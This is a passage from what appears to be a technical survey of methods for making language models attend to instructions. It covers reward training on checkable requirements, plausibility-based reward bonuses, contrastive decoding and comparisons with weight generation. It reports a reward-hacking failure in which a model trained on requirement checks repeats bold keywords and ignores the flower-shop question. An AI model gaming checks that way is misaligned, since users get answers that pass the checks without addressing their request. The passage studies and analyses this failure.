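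A model loses reward if it ignores a requirement that its usual response doesn't meet. For training to correct this, the model must already meet the requirement occasionally, because otherwise no response earns more reward for meeting it. *VerIF* (2025) found that this condition often holds. On the older benchmark IFEval, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeded was over 20% higher than the success rate of a single attempt.

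Pyatkin and colleagues' training raised the IFBench score of Tülu-3-8B, an open model, from 25.5 to 44.6, but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, which rates general helpfulness, from 33.5 to 21.3. One of their examples shows why. The trained model was asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices, in an answer of at least 972 words that included several keywords. It kept repeating the keywords in bold and never addressed the shop.

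Some of the gain depends on the kind of training. With the same prompts and checking programs, reinforcement learning scored 89.7 on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7, but on IFBench they scored only 30.6 and 29.3. The preferred and rejected responses in the DPO pairs did not swap roles, so this comparison doesn't test the method Li and colleagues use. Reinforcement learning took about a day on eight processors.

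Yoon and colleagues explain what the reward leaves out. For a request x, a requirement c and a response y, Bayes' rule gives

ln p(y | x, c) = ln p(c | y, x) + ln p(y | x) + constant

The checking program measures only the first term, whether the response meets the requirement. The second term measures how plausible the response is as an answer to the request, and a list of bold keywords scores very low on it.

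Simply rewarding the second term teaches the model to write repetitive text that is easy to predict. Yoon and colleagues instead give a small bonus when the response's average log-probability falls within a range. The lower end comes from the original model's response to the request with the requirement, and the upper end comes from its response to the request without the requirement. Anything above the range gets no reward.

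| Average over five small models | Requirements met on IFBench | Answer quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Reward for requirements only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| Yoon and colleagues' reward | 34.6% | 4.59 |

Their reward preserves quality but achieves less than half the improvement on requirements that the requirements-only reward does. Some of that larger improvement was worth little because it came from responses that neglected the request. On three other benchmarks, which grade responses against written criteria, models trained with their reward beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models trained with the requirements-only reward did so in 14 of 45.

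As a different remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model that scores general quality. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back to 30. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead. Their model drafts a document from an outline, with requirements that apply only to certain sections. They report that a model trained this way is much less prone to neglecting the main task.

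### Subtracting the prediction made without the instruction

The last approach needs no training. Before each word, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Instructive Decoding*, compute these scores twice, once with the real instruction and once with a missing or misleading one, and subtract part of the second set from the first:

adjusted score = z − ε × z̃

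Here z is the score with the real instruction, z̃ is the score with the missing or misleading one, and ε is usually 0.3. Suppose the instruction asks which language the French review is in, and the only candidates are "positive" and "French":

| | "positive" | "French" |
|---|---|---|
| With the instruction (z) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Without it (z̃) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Adjusted score (z − 0.3 × z̃) | 1.25 | 1.65 |

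The model would have answered "positive", out of habit. After the subtraction it answers "French", with a probability of 60% instead of 45%.

This only amplifies an effect that the instruction already has. If the scores are the same with and without the instruction, the adjusted scores are 0.7 times the originals and the ranking doesn't change. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) gives a general form of contrastive decoding, z + α(z − z̃), that makes the link with conditional mutual information clearer. This form produces the same ranking as the adjusted scores when α = ε/(1 − ε), which is 0.43 here. The difference z − z̃ equals LangForce's log ratio up to a constant, and the average of that log ratio is I(Y; I | X).

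Subtraction can also remove a correct answer, because it penalises the answer the model favours without the instruction even when that answer is right. Suppose the instruction asks for the review's sentiment, and the model scores "positive" 3.0 and "negative" 2.6. If the scores without the instruction are 3.0 and 1.0, the adjusted scores are 2.1 and 2.3, and the model wrongly answers "negative".

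Kim and colleagues got their best results with a misleading instruction that begins "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked." On the 119 unseen tasks, it raised a 3-billion-parameter model's ROUGE-L score from 45.4 to 46.7, and leaving the instruction out did nearly as well (46.4). The score rose by about six points on word analogies but fell by three on keyword tagging. Alpaca-7B, which had not been trained on this collection, improved from 23.6 to 31.4. The gains were much smaller when prompts also included two worked examples.

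These models date from 2022 and 2023 and probably had more to gain than today's. Work on models that answer questions about images supports the two limits above. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) studies a version that subtracts the prediction made with a degraded or missing image, and finds that this subtraction can suppress the "I can't tell" response that the instruction asks for. The proposed correction keeps the instruction's effect separate, but it does nothing if the model wasn't already responding to the instruction.

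The method needs access to the model's scores and two predictions for every word, or three with that correction.

### How these methods compare with weight generation

| Method | Does ignoring the instruction become costly in training? | Was there a swap test? | Does it work with ordinary models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several instructions per input | Yes, where the outputs differ | No | Yes |
| Flipped learning | Ignoring the answer does, and the instruction decides between answers | No | Yes, if the possible answers are known |
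| Contrastive training on paraphrases | No | No | Yes |
| Preference pairs that trade places | Yes | Partly, on changed instructions | Yes |
| Rewards for checkable requirements | Yes for the requirements, no for the main task | No | Yes |
| Contrastive decoding | No training involved | No | Yes, with access to the scores |
| Weight generation | Only if the data make it so | For facts in documents, not for task instructions | No, it needs a second network |

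Some of these methods should work well together. Lou and colleagues suggest combining MUFFIN with a training objective that makes models compare instructions, and cite Deb and colleagues' work on hypernetworks as a starting point. MUFFIN's data would give a hypernetwork an incentive to use the instruction, which it otherwise lacks, because a hypernetwork that generated the same weights for every instruction would do badly on inputs that each come with 46 different tasks. This holds only if the main model doesn't also get the instruction as text.

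Contrastive decoding could be combined with any of the other methods. With a hypernetwork, it would subtract the prediction made with weights generated from a wrong instruction. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) uses it to write training examples, so the trained model doesn't need two predictions per word. However, the paper contrasts a model before and after instruction tuning, rather than contrasting two instructions.

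None of these experiments compares its method directly with weight generation, and scores from separate studies vary too much to allow an indirect comparison. Three studies report scores on the 119 unseen tasks for a 3-billion-parameter T5 after ordinary training on Super-NaturalInstructions, with only the definition as text. The model scored 43.3 in Lou and colleagues' study, 45.4 in Kim and colleagues' and 48.9 in the study that introduced HINT. This 5.6-point spread is larger than both the gain from contrastive decoding and the amount by which HINT scored below a model given the instruction as text.

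The same problem affects comparisons between the newer methods. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Li and colleagues' preference pairs raised its IFBench score by 8.4 points, while training it with Pyatkin and colleagues' rewards raised the score by 14.6. But the two teams measured different starting scores, 26.5 and 31.3 respectively, and Pyatkin and colleagues used several times as many prompts.
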